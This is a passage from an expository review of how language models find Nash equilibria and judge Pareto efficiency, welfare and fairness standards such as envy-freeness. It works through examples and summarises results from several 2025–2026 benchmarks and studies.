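Even so, the model learned something general from training. It practiced only on 2×2 and 3×3 games, and before training its first attempt never solved a 5×5 game. Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The model trained on a solver's answers solved 95% of these but only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. It solved 6% when random payoffs surrounded the 3×3 game instead, so it wasn't just recognizing the smaller game. It could handle large tables when most of the actions could be ruled out.

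In the other training method, the model proposed strategies for both players and received a reward of 1 minus their normalized exploitability, without ever seeing a correct answer. Success rates on 5×5 games varied a lot between training runs, at 58%, 40% and 14%.

An exploitability reward still has an advantage over comparison with a solver's answer, because it gives full marks to any equilibrium. Suppose the payoffs in matching pennies shrink toward zero. Until they reach zero, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. At exactly zero, every profile is an equilibrium, and a solver may return "both always show heads". A grader that compared answers would then reject the fair coins, although neither player could gain by abandoning them. Nie and colleagues proved that exploitability doesn't jump like this. If no payoff changes by more than δ, the exploitability of a fixed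 profile (before normalization) changes by at most 2δ.

They also proved that one alternative fails with the common training method they analyzed. If a response contains both players' strategies and the method scores it once from each side of a zero-sum game, the rewards are r and −r. These cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from them.

The low scores before training are weak evidence about other models. The main experiments used a single 9-billion-parameter model and required answers in a strict format. The larger Qwen3-32B produced a valid answer only 8% of the time and solved none of the 2×2 games, though it had listed the pure equilibria of 99% of the games in *TMGBench*. The tasks differ, but Nie and colleagues attribute little of that failure to reasoning. Their comparison with textbook games also changes two things at once, because the anonymous games have no names and unfamiliar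 payoffs. All the scores measure how well a model finds an equilibrium. A model that can't find the equilibrium of a 5×5 game might still be able to check a proposed one, which requires computing ten expected payoffs and making some comparisons.

### Playing against an equilibrium

The best models of 2026 play unfamiliar games very well. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 new two-player betting games with hidden cards and solved 27 of them exactly. The study had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy and measured the *regret* of each decision, the expected payoff a player gives up by not choosing the best available action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had zero regret on 99.1% of its decisions. The five frontier models roughly broke even against the equilibrium strategy, while the three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

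Zero regret is easier to achieve than equilibrium play. Against a fair coin in matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good, so a player who always shows heads has zero regret on every move. But the exploitability of that profile is 1, because an opponent who knows the player always shows heads can win every time. Similarly, Shadarevian and colleagues found that their models typically didn't randomize as equilibrium play does, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. The resulting losses appeared to be small, at about 0.06 chips per deal for the top models against a best-responding opponent, though this estimate assumes that the rest of their moves follow the equilibrium.

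Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to graders. Language models wrote complete strategies as computer programs, and other models played against these programs, sometimes with a full description of the strategy. In five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible responses, which they scored as 1 and 0. With the description, three frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (scores above 1 are sampling noise). Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. The older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 with or without the description.

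The main step in checking an equilibrium is finding the best response to a known strategy. A grader would also have to compare that response's payoff with what the player gets now, and repeat both steps for every player. So the frontier models probably have the skills to check games of this size. The hardest games in the set were too large for the researchers to solve exactly on one machine, so nobody knows how close the models came to perfect play in them.

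### When the action names decide the answer

Older models could appear to understand an equilibrium when they were responding to words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models each play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. When asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated every time, while the smallest nearly always defected, which is the equilibrium action in a single round.

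The researchers then changed the presentation one step at a time. Removing the original prompt's statement that mutual defection was the equilibrium made little difference, but renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square" had a large effect. They also tried six social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, part of a set of 48 random games.

| Model | Cooperation, named game | Cooperation, neutral labels | Cooperation, six random dilemmas | Near equilibrium, 48 random games |
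|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 72% | 0–95% | 8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 52% | 7–39% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 36% | 4–11% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 47% | 0–1% | 42% |

When the game was named, only the smallest model appeared to understand the equilibrium. But it cooperated more than any of the others once the labels were neutral, so it had apparently recognized the game without working through the payoffs. A grader could also neglect the payoffs, either by approving an outcome because the actions sound cooperative or by recalling that "both defect" is the textbook answer.

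Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the smallest model. Its middle layers leaned toward defection, its later layers shifted toward cooperation, and the last layer partly reversed that shift. They could move the probability of cooperation from 0 to 0.925 by fixing the strength of one internal signal, which is good evidence about this one model. Their broader claim, that the size of the final reversal tracks behavior across three models, is weaker because they misread their own results. They describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 from equilibrium as full cooperation, but on their scale it means equilibrium play.

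That distance of 0.00 came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. These prompts also moved the two Qwen models most of the way to equilibrium, though results varied widely between runs. The constant cooperation therefore occurred mainly when models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

The distance measure compares how often players choose each action with the equilibrium probabilities, but it ignores the order of their choices. A grader could easily make the same mistake. In matching pennies, some models alternated between the two actions, which gives the right frequencies. In some runs, one player won every round even though the measured distance was zero. The losing player could have done better by breaking the pattern at any time.

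### Likely slips and cases that reveal them

A grader might mistake an equilibrium for the best joint outcome. Published work can encourage this mistake by treating equilibrium as a score to beat. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves, with no communication. It scored the total payoff on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven kinds of game, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two others.

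In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a score above 0 means the players moved away from equilibrium. In other games, the best joint outcome is itself an equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues illustrate "beating Nash" with two agents who both choose action A and get (3,2) instead of the (1.2,1.2) they could expect from the mixed equilibrium. These payoffs fit Battle of the Sexes. In that game, (3,2) is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get nothing, so the agents beat the mixed equilibrium by reaching another one.

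This study shows that strong models often steer toward good joint outcomes even when told to maximize their own reward. If a similar tendency affected their grading, they would be too generous to those outcomes. High scores in the study don't prove that the models misunderstood equilibrium, though. The models were told that they were playing copies of themselves, and a player who expects its counterpart to reason identically has some grounds for cooperating.

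Favoring cooperation is a slightly different mistake from favoring high totals, though the two usually lead to the same verdicts. They lead to different verdicts in the earlier variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 7, more than the two players' total from mutual cooperation. Neither lone defection nor mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that game. A grader that approves lone defection is favoring the higher total, while one that approves mutual cooperation is responding to the label or the equal payoffs.

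A grader may also find one equilibrium and reject all the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 18% on games with two equilibria would be consistent with this, although the published scores don't show whether the model left out equilibria or added wrong outcomes. In Chicken, which has three equilibria, a grader that compared each proposal with the one equilibrium it remembered would reject the other two.

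The cases below distinguish a correct check from these habits. They use the standard payoffs given earlier, except the last, where a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5.

| Proposed profile | Equilibrium? | Habit that gives the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | No: either gains by defecting | looking for the best total or for cooperation |
| Stag Hunt: both hunt hare | Yes: a lone stag hunter catches nothing | looking for the best total or for cooperation |
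| Battle of the Sexes: both go to the football | Yes: going to the opera alone pays nothing | treating the opera as the only equilibrium |
| Matching pennies: both toss fair coins | Yes: no action does better than another | considering only pure strategies |
| Altered Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | Yes: defecting alone lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 2 | recalling the textbook answer |

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the altered game, since a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. A grader that relies on memory would judge that outcome correctly, so a test needs to cover both outcomes.

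## Judging Pareto efficiency and total welfare

To test for Nash equilibrium, a grader considers changes by one player at a time and checks only whether that player would gain. For Pareto efficiency, it must compare everyone's payoffs across all feasible outcomes, including those that only a joint change could reach. It looks for an outcome that *dominates* the one under review, meaning that someone does better and no one does worse.

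### The search for a better deal

Suppose two people have a deal that is worth 3 to each of them, and they could replace it with any of four others.

| Deal | Payoffs | Pareto-efficient | Better for both than the current deal | Highest total | Equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (3,3) | no | no | no | yes |
| A | (4,6) | no | yes | no | no |
| B | (5,5) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | (4,8) | yes | yes | yes | no |
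| D | (9,1) | yes | no | no | no |

A grader checks deal A by comparing it with the other deals. Going back to the current deal would hurt both people. Deal B would lower the second person's payoff from 6 to 5, and D would lower it to 1. Deal C leaves the first person at 4 and raises the second to 8, so C dominates A, and A is inefficient. A grader that started with C could stop after that one comparison. But it can approve B only after comparing it with all four alternatives and finding that each one hurts somebody.

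C is the only deal that dominates A, so a grader that overlooks C will call A efficient even if it gets every other comparison right. A grader that wrongly assumes the two people could get (6,6) will make the opposite error and call B inefficient. An "inefficient" verdict is easier to verify than an "efficient" one, because the grader can name the better deal and a reader can check it.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game with far more deals. Six parties negotiate over a sports complex, and the options on five issues combine into 720 possible deals, so confirming that one is efficient means comparing it with the other 719. If every deal gave the parties its listed scores, 705 of the 720 would be efficient, because almost any change hurts at least one party. A grader that always answered "efficient" would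 then judge about 98% of the deals correctly.

The game's actual rules give each party a fallback score when a deal lacks enough support, which rules out most of the 720 deals. In the base game, 62 of the 77 acceptable deals are efficient, so García and colleagues' conclusion that the parties cannot improve on an acceptable deal together is roughly true there. In another version, only 34 of the 89 acceptable deals are efficient, and each of the other 55 could be changed so that someone gains and no one loses.

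### Three ideas that resemble efficiency

A deal can improve on the current one and still be inefficient. Deal A is better for both people than the current deal, but deal C dominates it. Deal D is efficient because switching from it to any other deal would hurt the first person, even though D cuts the second person's payoff from 3 to 1.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After 75 pairs had agreed on terms, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised contract, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 cases. The model almost never changed the price, but it added terms on matters such as payment timing and the transfer of the domain.

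Yang and Nyarko take this as a sign that the model could identify "Pareto-dominant agreements", meaning agreements that improve on the original contracts. They didn't calculate payoffs, so the revised contracts may still have been well short of efficient. They also acknowledge that the offer's "win-win" framing could explain part of the higher satisfaction participants reported, and it may have encouraged people to accept.

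Deal B can reveal whether a grader is confusing Pareto efficiency with total welfare. B is efficient, but its payoffs add up to 10 and deal C's add up to 12, so a grader that judged efficiency by total payoff would wrongly reject B. The same grader would judge the current deal, deal A and deal C correctly.

Equality is a separate standard. The current deal is perfectly equal but inefficient, while C is efficient but gives one person twice as much as the other. "Win-win" is vaguer, because it can mean that both people gain, as they do in A, or that they gain about equally.

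The difference is easiest to see in sales where only the price is negotiable, which Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) study in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Suppose the seller will take no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. At a price of $61, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $39. At $80, each gains $20. Both prices are efficient and produce the highest possible total gain, $40. The only inefficient result is no sale. If the seller's minimum were above the buyer's maximum, though, walking away would be efficient, so a grader can't judge a failed negotiation without knowing both limits.

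Models don't seem to require equality when they propose allocations themselves. Hosseini and Khanna found that models, unlike people, mostly returned efficient allocations even when the payoffs were very unequal. Models may behave differently when they judge allocations instead of proposing them.

### GT-HarmBench and its overlapping standards

*GT-HarmBench* has a known best outcome for each of its 1,535 scenarios. The scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalog of AI risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries that involve several parties acting strategically, matched them to six two-by-two games, and wrote a story and payoffs for each match. GPT-5.1 then reviewed the results, and the developers dropped about 15% as unrealistic or a poor fit for the game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development,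 while a rival state makes the same choice.

The developers use total welfare, Rawlsian welfare and Nash social welfare to measure how good an outcome is for the players as a group. They calculate Nash social welfare as (u₁ − m₁)(u₂ − m₂), where uᵢ is player i's payoff from the outcome and mᵢ is their lowest payoff in the game. Many payoffs are negative, so without the subtraction, an outcome that gave each player −5 would score 25, the same as one that gave each player 5.

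The 10% of scenarios in which these measures disagree are all versions of Chicken, where the Rawlsian choice is always for both players to swerve. That outcome has the highest total welfare in 61% of the benchmark's 379 versions of Chicken, ties for the highest with a one-sided outcome in 33%, and has a lower total in 6%. The Rawlsian choice therefore does not maximize total welfare in only about 23 scenarios in the whole benchmark.

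The same scenarios would be much better for testing whether a grader confuses total welfare with Pareto efficiency. Mutual cooperation has the highest total in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, but an outcome where only one player defects is also efficient, since any change would hurt the defector. The two standards also differ in about two-thirds of the Chicken scenarios. Altogether, nearly half of the benchmark would reveal whether a grader judges efficiency by adding up payoffs.

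A grader reading only the stories would have trouble judging total welfare in Chicken for another reason. When the developers redrew the payoffs at random but kept each player's ranking of the outcomes, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the Chicken draws. It never changed in the other games, although for the Prisoner's Dilemma the developers allowed only payoffs that kept mutual cooperation's total highest. A story that conveys only the rankings is enough to judge Pareto efficiency, but usually not to find the highest total in Chicken.

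The published results measure how models play games. Two copies of a model each chose an action, and the table shows how often their choices produced the highest total welfare.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 44% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
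| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 81% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 50% | 26% | 85% | 46% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

(The last column includes 28 scenarios of a sixth game, in which one action is best for everyone. Nearly every model got all of them right.)

A low score here is weak evidence of bad judgment. DeepSeek V3.2 may correctly judge that mutual cooperation has the highest total and still defect. In support of this reading, adding the payoffs to the stories gave the models more of the information they needed to find the highest total, yet in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken they reached it 10.6 percentage points less often and played the equilibrium more. In another test, models playing Chicken read a proposed contract under which the other side would swerve. They often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. In Battle of the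 Sexes, two outcomes tie for the highest total, so a pair can miss both just because each copy picks a different one.

High scores are just as hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached the highest total welfare 72% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2, but it could have done so by picking whichever action sounded more cooperative.

One part of the study did involve judging, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeling the considerations in other models' reasoning, such as total welfare or concern for the worst-off. On 60 samples, its agreement with two experts was 0.74 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, almost as high as the experts' agreement with each other, 0.79. This is good evidence that a strong model can recognize these standards in someone's reasoning, though applying them to an outcome is a separate task.

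### Agreements that leave value unclaimed

Each player in *GT-HarmBench* had two actions. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contracts with many more possibilities. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which models negotiate over online purchases, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. A contract sets a price and other terms, such as the delivery speed or the length of a lease. Each model is given only its own side's preferences, but the benchmark can use both sides' preferences to calculate the best possible result.

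If T stands for all the terms other than the price p, the utilities have the form

buyer: V − p + b(T)
seller: p − C + s(T)

V is the buyer's basic value for the product, C is the seller's basic cost, and b(T) and s(T) are what the terms T are worth to the buyer and the seller. Their payoffs add up to V − C + b(T) + s(T). The price cancels out, so it affects only how the gains are divided.

When one buyer and one seller can adjust the price, the Pareto-efficient deals are the ones with the highest total welfare. Suppose a longer lease would cost a tenant 50 and be worth 200 to the landlord. If they agree to it and lower the rent by 100, the tenant gains 50 and the landlord gains 100. Whenever different terms would raise the total, some change in price lets both sides gain. Once the total is at its maximum, one side can gain only at the other's expense. Tasks with one buyer, one seller and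 an adjustable price therefore can't show whether a grader confuses the two standards. If the rent were fixed, the longer lease would still raise the total but hurt the tenant, so the shorter lease would also be efficient.

Models nearly always reached agreement, with between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. But the average agreed contract produced only 57% to 67% of the maximum joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the efficient frontier most often, but in only 21.2% of its agreements, even though Liu and colleagues counted any contract within 5% of the maximum as reaching it. No model combined efficiency with a reasonably even split in more than 8.9% of agreements.

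The low timeout rates also make the models look more successful than they were. InternVL3-38B, the weakest of the five models, averaged 57% of the maximum in its agreements but only 29% over all tasks. The second average counts failures as zero, along with contracts that left one side worse off than no deal. Roughly half of its tasks must have scored zero, but only 8.2% timed out, so presumably many of its agreements left one side worse off.

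AgenticPay's headline score mixes efficiency with equality. A deal reached in the first round scores 20 + 320·r_b·r_s, where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's shares of the maximum joint gain. An efficient contract with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore scores 48.8, while one that wastes 30% of the possible gain but gives each side 0.35 scores 59.2. The score is a reasonable measure of a good deal, but a developer who used it to reward efficiency would partly be rewarding equal splits.

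The negotiators' poor results don't show that they would be poor graders. They had to guess the other side's preferences, while a grader with both sets of preferences could find the maximum total welfare by choosing, for each term, the option with the highest combined value.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on negotiating multi-week catering contracts. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When supplies were predictable, the contracts were fairly efficient, and some lay on the computed frontier. But in one setting with very unpredictable prices, spoilage and deliveries, contracts benefited both sides on average in only three of the nine model pairings. Overall, 15.1% of the contracts did not benefit both sides, and models often accepted a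 worse offer than one they had passed up earlier.

Those errors are closer to errors in judging, because a model has to estimate what a contract is worth to it before accepting. But it estimates only its own payoff, without the other side's private information.

The catering study also has a realistic example of an overlooked option. The models never added contingency clauses to their contracts, such as a lower payment after a missed delivery, unless prompted. Sajja and colleagues computed the frontier with and without such clauses and found that allowing them made better results possible for both sides. A grader that compares a contract only with others that lack these clauses can therefore wrongly judge it efficient.

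### Asking a model which result is better

Some negotiation studies use models as judges but have no computed answer to check their judgments against. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma-3-27b read pairs of negotiations and choose the one more favorable to the buyer. It chose the paper's prompting method over an older one about 85% of the time. Favorability to the buyer has little to do with efficiency, since a lower price for the same product helps the buyer and hurts the seller.

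Oh and colleagues present Gemma's choices as support for their method, which also did better on a score calculated from prices and products. Gemma's choices and the score agree on average, but this doesn't show whether Gemma was right about any particular pair. The simulator contains the buyer's maximum price and the seller's cost, so one could check the buyer's gains case by case.

Studies also commonly compare model judges with human opinion. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compared them with legal experts on simulated mediation cases. When judging how satisfied the parties were, the models agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.229 to 0.358. The experts agreed with one another at only 0.344, so the models' low scores are weak evidence of how accurate they were.

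Tests that compare a model's judgments of Pareto efficiency with computed answers are harder to find. Kwon and colleagues ran one, but with a model from 2022 and four small games. The grader in *GTAlign* receives the Pareto-optimal actions in its prompt, so its scores don't measure whether it can identify them itself. Pan and colleagues' test of pairwise comparisons is more informative, because deciding whether one response beats another under a Pareto rule is the same task as deciding whether one outcome dominates another.

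Their error rates give a rough idea of how mistakes would accumulate over a full search. When neither response dominated, even the most careful model in their main test named a winner 9% of the time. If half of these errors favor the alternative over the outcome under review, and errors are independent, a grader making four comparisons would wrongly reject an efficient outcome up to 17% of the time (1 − 0.955⁴). With reasoning modes switched on, models made only 2 errors in 9,720 judgments. At that rate, the same calculation gives about a 7% chance of a wrong rejection over all 719 comparisons in the six-party negotiation. A model that checks only the most promising alternatives is more likely to approve an inefficient deal, because it may skip the better one.

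## Judging envy-freeness and other fairness standards

A grader can check envy-freeness without the search through alternatives that Pareto efficiency requires. A prompt from *Fair Like Us?* makes a good example. Four pirates have split ten pieces of treasure, and one of them, called Kim here, values the shares like this:

| Who has it | Goods, with their value to Kim | Total value to Kim |
|---|---|---|
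| Kim | rum barrel 46, jacket 12 | 58 |
| Pirate 1 | treasure map 15, stone bust 2 | 17 |
| Pirate 2 | silver brick 48, trophy 13, radio 12 | 73 |
| Pirate 3 | diamond 40, necklace 27, basketball 26 | 93 |

### The envy check

Kim's own share is worth 58 to Kim, and the other three shares are worth 17, 73 and 93. Kim envies Pirates 2 and 3, and one case of envy is enough to show that the allocation is not envy-free. Confirming that an allocation among four people is envy-free takes 12 comparisons, three for each person, and this prompt gives only the values for Kim's three.

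As with Ana and Ben, envy depends only on the values of the person who might feel it. In another prompt from the same study, a pirate values their own share at 55 and Pirate 2's share at 37, so they don't envy Pirate 2. Pirate 2 values their own share at 79. A grader that compared 55 with 79 would be checking equitability and would wrongly report envy.

### Weaker standards and how they relate

Envy-free allocations often don't exist when goods are indivisible, so researchers use several weaker standards. Below, n is the number of people, M is the full set of goods, and uᵢ(Aᵢ) is the value person i places on their own share.

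- *Proportionality*: everyone gets at least 1/n of the value they place on all the goods, so uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(M)/n.
- *Envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1): whenever person i envies person j, the envy would disappear if j gave up some single good.
- *Proportionality up to one good* (PROP1): everyone would reach 1/n if they could add one good from somebody else's share.
- *Maximin share*: everyone gets at least what they could secure by sorting the goods into n piles and then receiving the worst pile.

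(The last one adds a third meaning to "maximin". It is closer to a security level than to Rawls, since it depends only on one person's values and involves no comparison between people.)

Kim values the whole treasure at 241, so a proportional share would be worth 60.25. Kim's share is worth only 58, but it passes the other three tests. Kim would value Pirate 3's share at 53 without the diamond and Pirate 2's share at 25 without the silver brick, both less than 58. Adding the silver brick to Kim's share would raise its value to 106, which is more than 60.25. Kim's maximin share is 57, because the best way for Kim to sort the goods into four piles gives piles worth 57, 58, 60 and 66.

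If Kim swapped the jacket for Pirate 1's treasure map, Kim's share would be worth 61. That is more than a quarter of the total, which satisfies proportionality for Kim, but the allocation would not be envy-free because Kim would still envy Pirate 3, whose share is worth 93.

The table shows how the standards relate when all the goods are allocated and the value of a share is the sum of the values of its goods.

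| Standard met | Standards that follow | Standards it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | all four below | none |
| Proportionality | maximin share, PROP1 | envy-freeness, EF1 |
| EF1 | PROP1 | envy-freeness, proportionality, maximin share |
| Maximin share | PROP1 | envy-freeness, proportionality, EF1 |
| PROP1 | none | all four above |

Most of these implications follow from comparing a share with the average. If I value no share above my own, mine is worth at least the average, which is 1/n of the total. The worst of n piles can't be worth more than the average pile, so a proportional share is worth at least as much as a maximin share. Under EF1, my share plus the best good outside it is worth at least as much to me as any share, so together they are worth at least the average too.

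Maximin share fairness implies PROP1. Suppose no single extra good would bring my share up to 1/n. Then every good outside my share is worth less than the gap between my share and 1/n. I could deal those goods into n − 1 piles, stopping each pile as soon as it was better than my share, and still have goods left over. Adding them to my share would make an nth pile that is also better. My maximin share would then be higher than what I have.

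A proportional allocation can fail EF1, and an EF1 allocation can fall short of the maximin share, so the gaps in the table are real. Suppose three people divide some goods, and I get one that I value at 6. The second person gets three goods that I value at 4 each, and the third gets nothing I want. My share is proportional because 6 is a third of the total value of 18. But the allocation fails EF1, because the second person would still have goods worth 8 to me after giving one up. Now suppose two people divide goods that I value at 2, 1 and 1, and I get only one of the 1s. This allocation is EF1 because my envy disappears if the other person gives up the 2. But my maximin share is 2, which I could have secured by dividing the goods into {2} and {1, 1}.

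With two people, envy-freeness and proportionality are the same standard if every good is assigned. In the earlier three-goods example, leaving Z unassigned gave Ana 45 and Ben 40 out of 100. Neither envied the other, but both had less than a proportional share.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) point out in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that an EF1 allocation always exists, while one that gives everyone their maximin share may not. People can reach an EF1 allocation by taking turns picking their favorite remaining good. Nobody then envies someone who picked after them, and any envy of someone who picked earlier would disappear without that person's first pick. So a grader that checks for full envy-freeness when it was told to check only for EF1 may reject every possible allocation.

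### Stricter than people

None of the studies below asked a model whether a given allocation was "envy-free". *Fair Like Us?* comes closest, because its models judged allocations instead of proposing them. But its prompts asked what was acceptable or whether to trade, without naming a standard, and they cast the model as one of the recipients.

The researchers reused questions that 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, had answered in an earlier study. Each person judged ten allocations of ten goods among four people, in one of five formats:

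| Format | Shares shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | own | own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | everyone's | own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | everyone's | own | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | everyone's | own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | everyone's | own and others' | Keep your share or swap? |

Each model answered the same 1,500 yes-or-no questions in the same order. The share of answers that matched those of the corresponding person ranged from 55% for DeepSeek-R1 to 67% for Phi-4-14B, a small open model. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, matched 61% of the time. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed most with one another.

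The next table shows how often people and four of the models accepted a share, or declined to swap it, for each kind of allocation.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | PROP1 | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
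| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

People and models put the standards in much the same order, but most models distinguished between them far more sharply. The researchers built the allocations in the last three columns so that the person answering always had someone to envy, though in format 1 they couldn't see this. Rejecting those shares is therefore correct under envy-freeness but wrong under the weaker standard each allocation was built to meet. GPT-5.6-Terra's answers look a lot like those of someone applying envy-freeness strictly. Its 47% for proportional allocations could fit this too, because only some proportional shares leave their owner with someone to envy.

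If that reading is right, low agreement with people is weak evidence of whether a model can apply a definition. People accepted 39% of the EF1 shares, so a perfect envy check, which rejects them all, would have matched people on only 61% of those questions. Phi-4-14B agreed with people more often than GPT-5.6-Terra did, but it accepted 22% of shares whose owner could see a better one. Neither model was breaking an instruction, because neither had been asked to check for envy-freeness.

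Training on human answers can make this worse. Fine-tuning Phi-4-14B on 1,190 of them raised its agreement with people on the acceptability questions in formats 2 and 4, but the model had learned to answer "yes" every time. Measuring only agreement would have made this look like an improvement.

The models mostly remained as strict when the story changed, for example from pirates to siblings or competitors, but there were some large exceptions. Phi-4-14B accepted every proportional share of the treasure in format 1, but only 27% of proportional shares when the story was about refugees sharing relief supplies. Adding the sentence "You are a generous person who cares about the well-being of others" reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of shares worth at least half the total from 100% to 37%, presumably because it now judged them too big. Its acceptance of maximin shares rose from zero to 35%.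 Graders' instructions often include a persona, and these results are a good reason to test its effect.

### The criterion follows the question

The study also looked at which rule the models were using. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B, wrote out their reasoning, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled the main criterion in each response. For allocations that were not envy-free, the labels depended heavily on the format:

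| Question | Information shown | Main criterion | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | own share, own values | proportionality | 75–100% |
| Acceptable? | all shares, own values | proportionality | 28–47% |
| Acceptable? | all shares, everyone's values | envy-freeness | 56–95% |
| Keep or swap? | all shares | own payoff | 65–97% |

The fairness criterion the models used depended much more on the question and the information supplied with it than on the properties of the allocation. But when an allocation was envy-free, the models mostly reasoned about envy whichever question they were asked.

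This can reverse a verdict even when the goods and Kim's values stay the same. Suppose Kim has the share worth 61. If a model judges acceptability by checking whether the share is at least a quarter of the total, it will accept the share. If offered a swap, the same model will take Pirate 3's share, which is worth 93. The study counts that swap as judging the original share unfair.

The table's shifts between "own payoff" and "envy-freeness" matter less for verdicts than they seem to, because both reasons lead to the same answer about one's own share. A person who cares only about their own payoff will swap exactly when somebody else's share is worth more to them, which is the test for envy. Shifts between either of these reasons and proportionality do change verdicts.

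The exception for envy-free allocations is also less certain than the other results. The labeling prompt included the standard that the allocation was known to satisfy, which explains some of DeepSeek-R1's labeling errors described earlier. Both labelers had the same prompt, so this hint may have biased some labels toward envy-freeness even where they agreed.

The labeling prompt also spelled out the formal definitions. According to the researchers, models without them tend to treat an equal split as proportional and general dissatisfaction as envy. They don't report how often this happens, but they directly observed models confuse these concepts while grading.

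DeepSeek-R1's choices as a participant show why declining to swap is a poor measure of whether a respondent considers a division fair. In format 5, respondents could see whether a swap would hurt the other pirate. When a swap would help only themselves, people took it 72% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 99%, but DeepSeek-R1 took it only 35% of the time. It often kept a share that it valued less than somebody else's, and the study counted that as a "fair" verdict. Across the four formats that showed everyone's shares, DeepSeek-R1's rate of "fair" verdicts rose from 25% on the acceptability question to 46% on the swap question, while people's fell from 73% to 31%. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate hardly changed (30% and 26%).

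A grader normally judges other people's shares, but the study leaves research on impartial observers to future work. The question would probably influence the grader's judgment less if it named a standard, though nobody appears to have measured how much less. Until someone does, "Would each person accept this?" and "Would anyone rather have another share?" are best treated as asking for judgments by different standards.

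### Proposing a division and choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna put four models from 2024 in the position of an outsider who decides for everyone, and asked them for the fairest allocation in ten small problems, 100 times each. The problems came from a 2007 questionnaire, which also provided human answers for comparison.

People proposed an equitable allocation in 31% of their answers, and the models in only 6.5% to 8.5%. In one problem, one possible division gave each of the three people 45. About a third of people chose it, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 tries, and the other models never did. The models did better with envy-freeness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proposals were envy-free 51% of the time, compared with 44% for people, 41% for GPT-4o, 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for Llama 3.

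These low rates could mean that models don't value equality or that they can't find equal divisions. The models' explanations partly support the second possibility. The models typically gave out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This method often produces a high total payoff and sometimes an envy-free division, but rarely equal payoffs.

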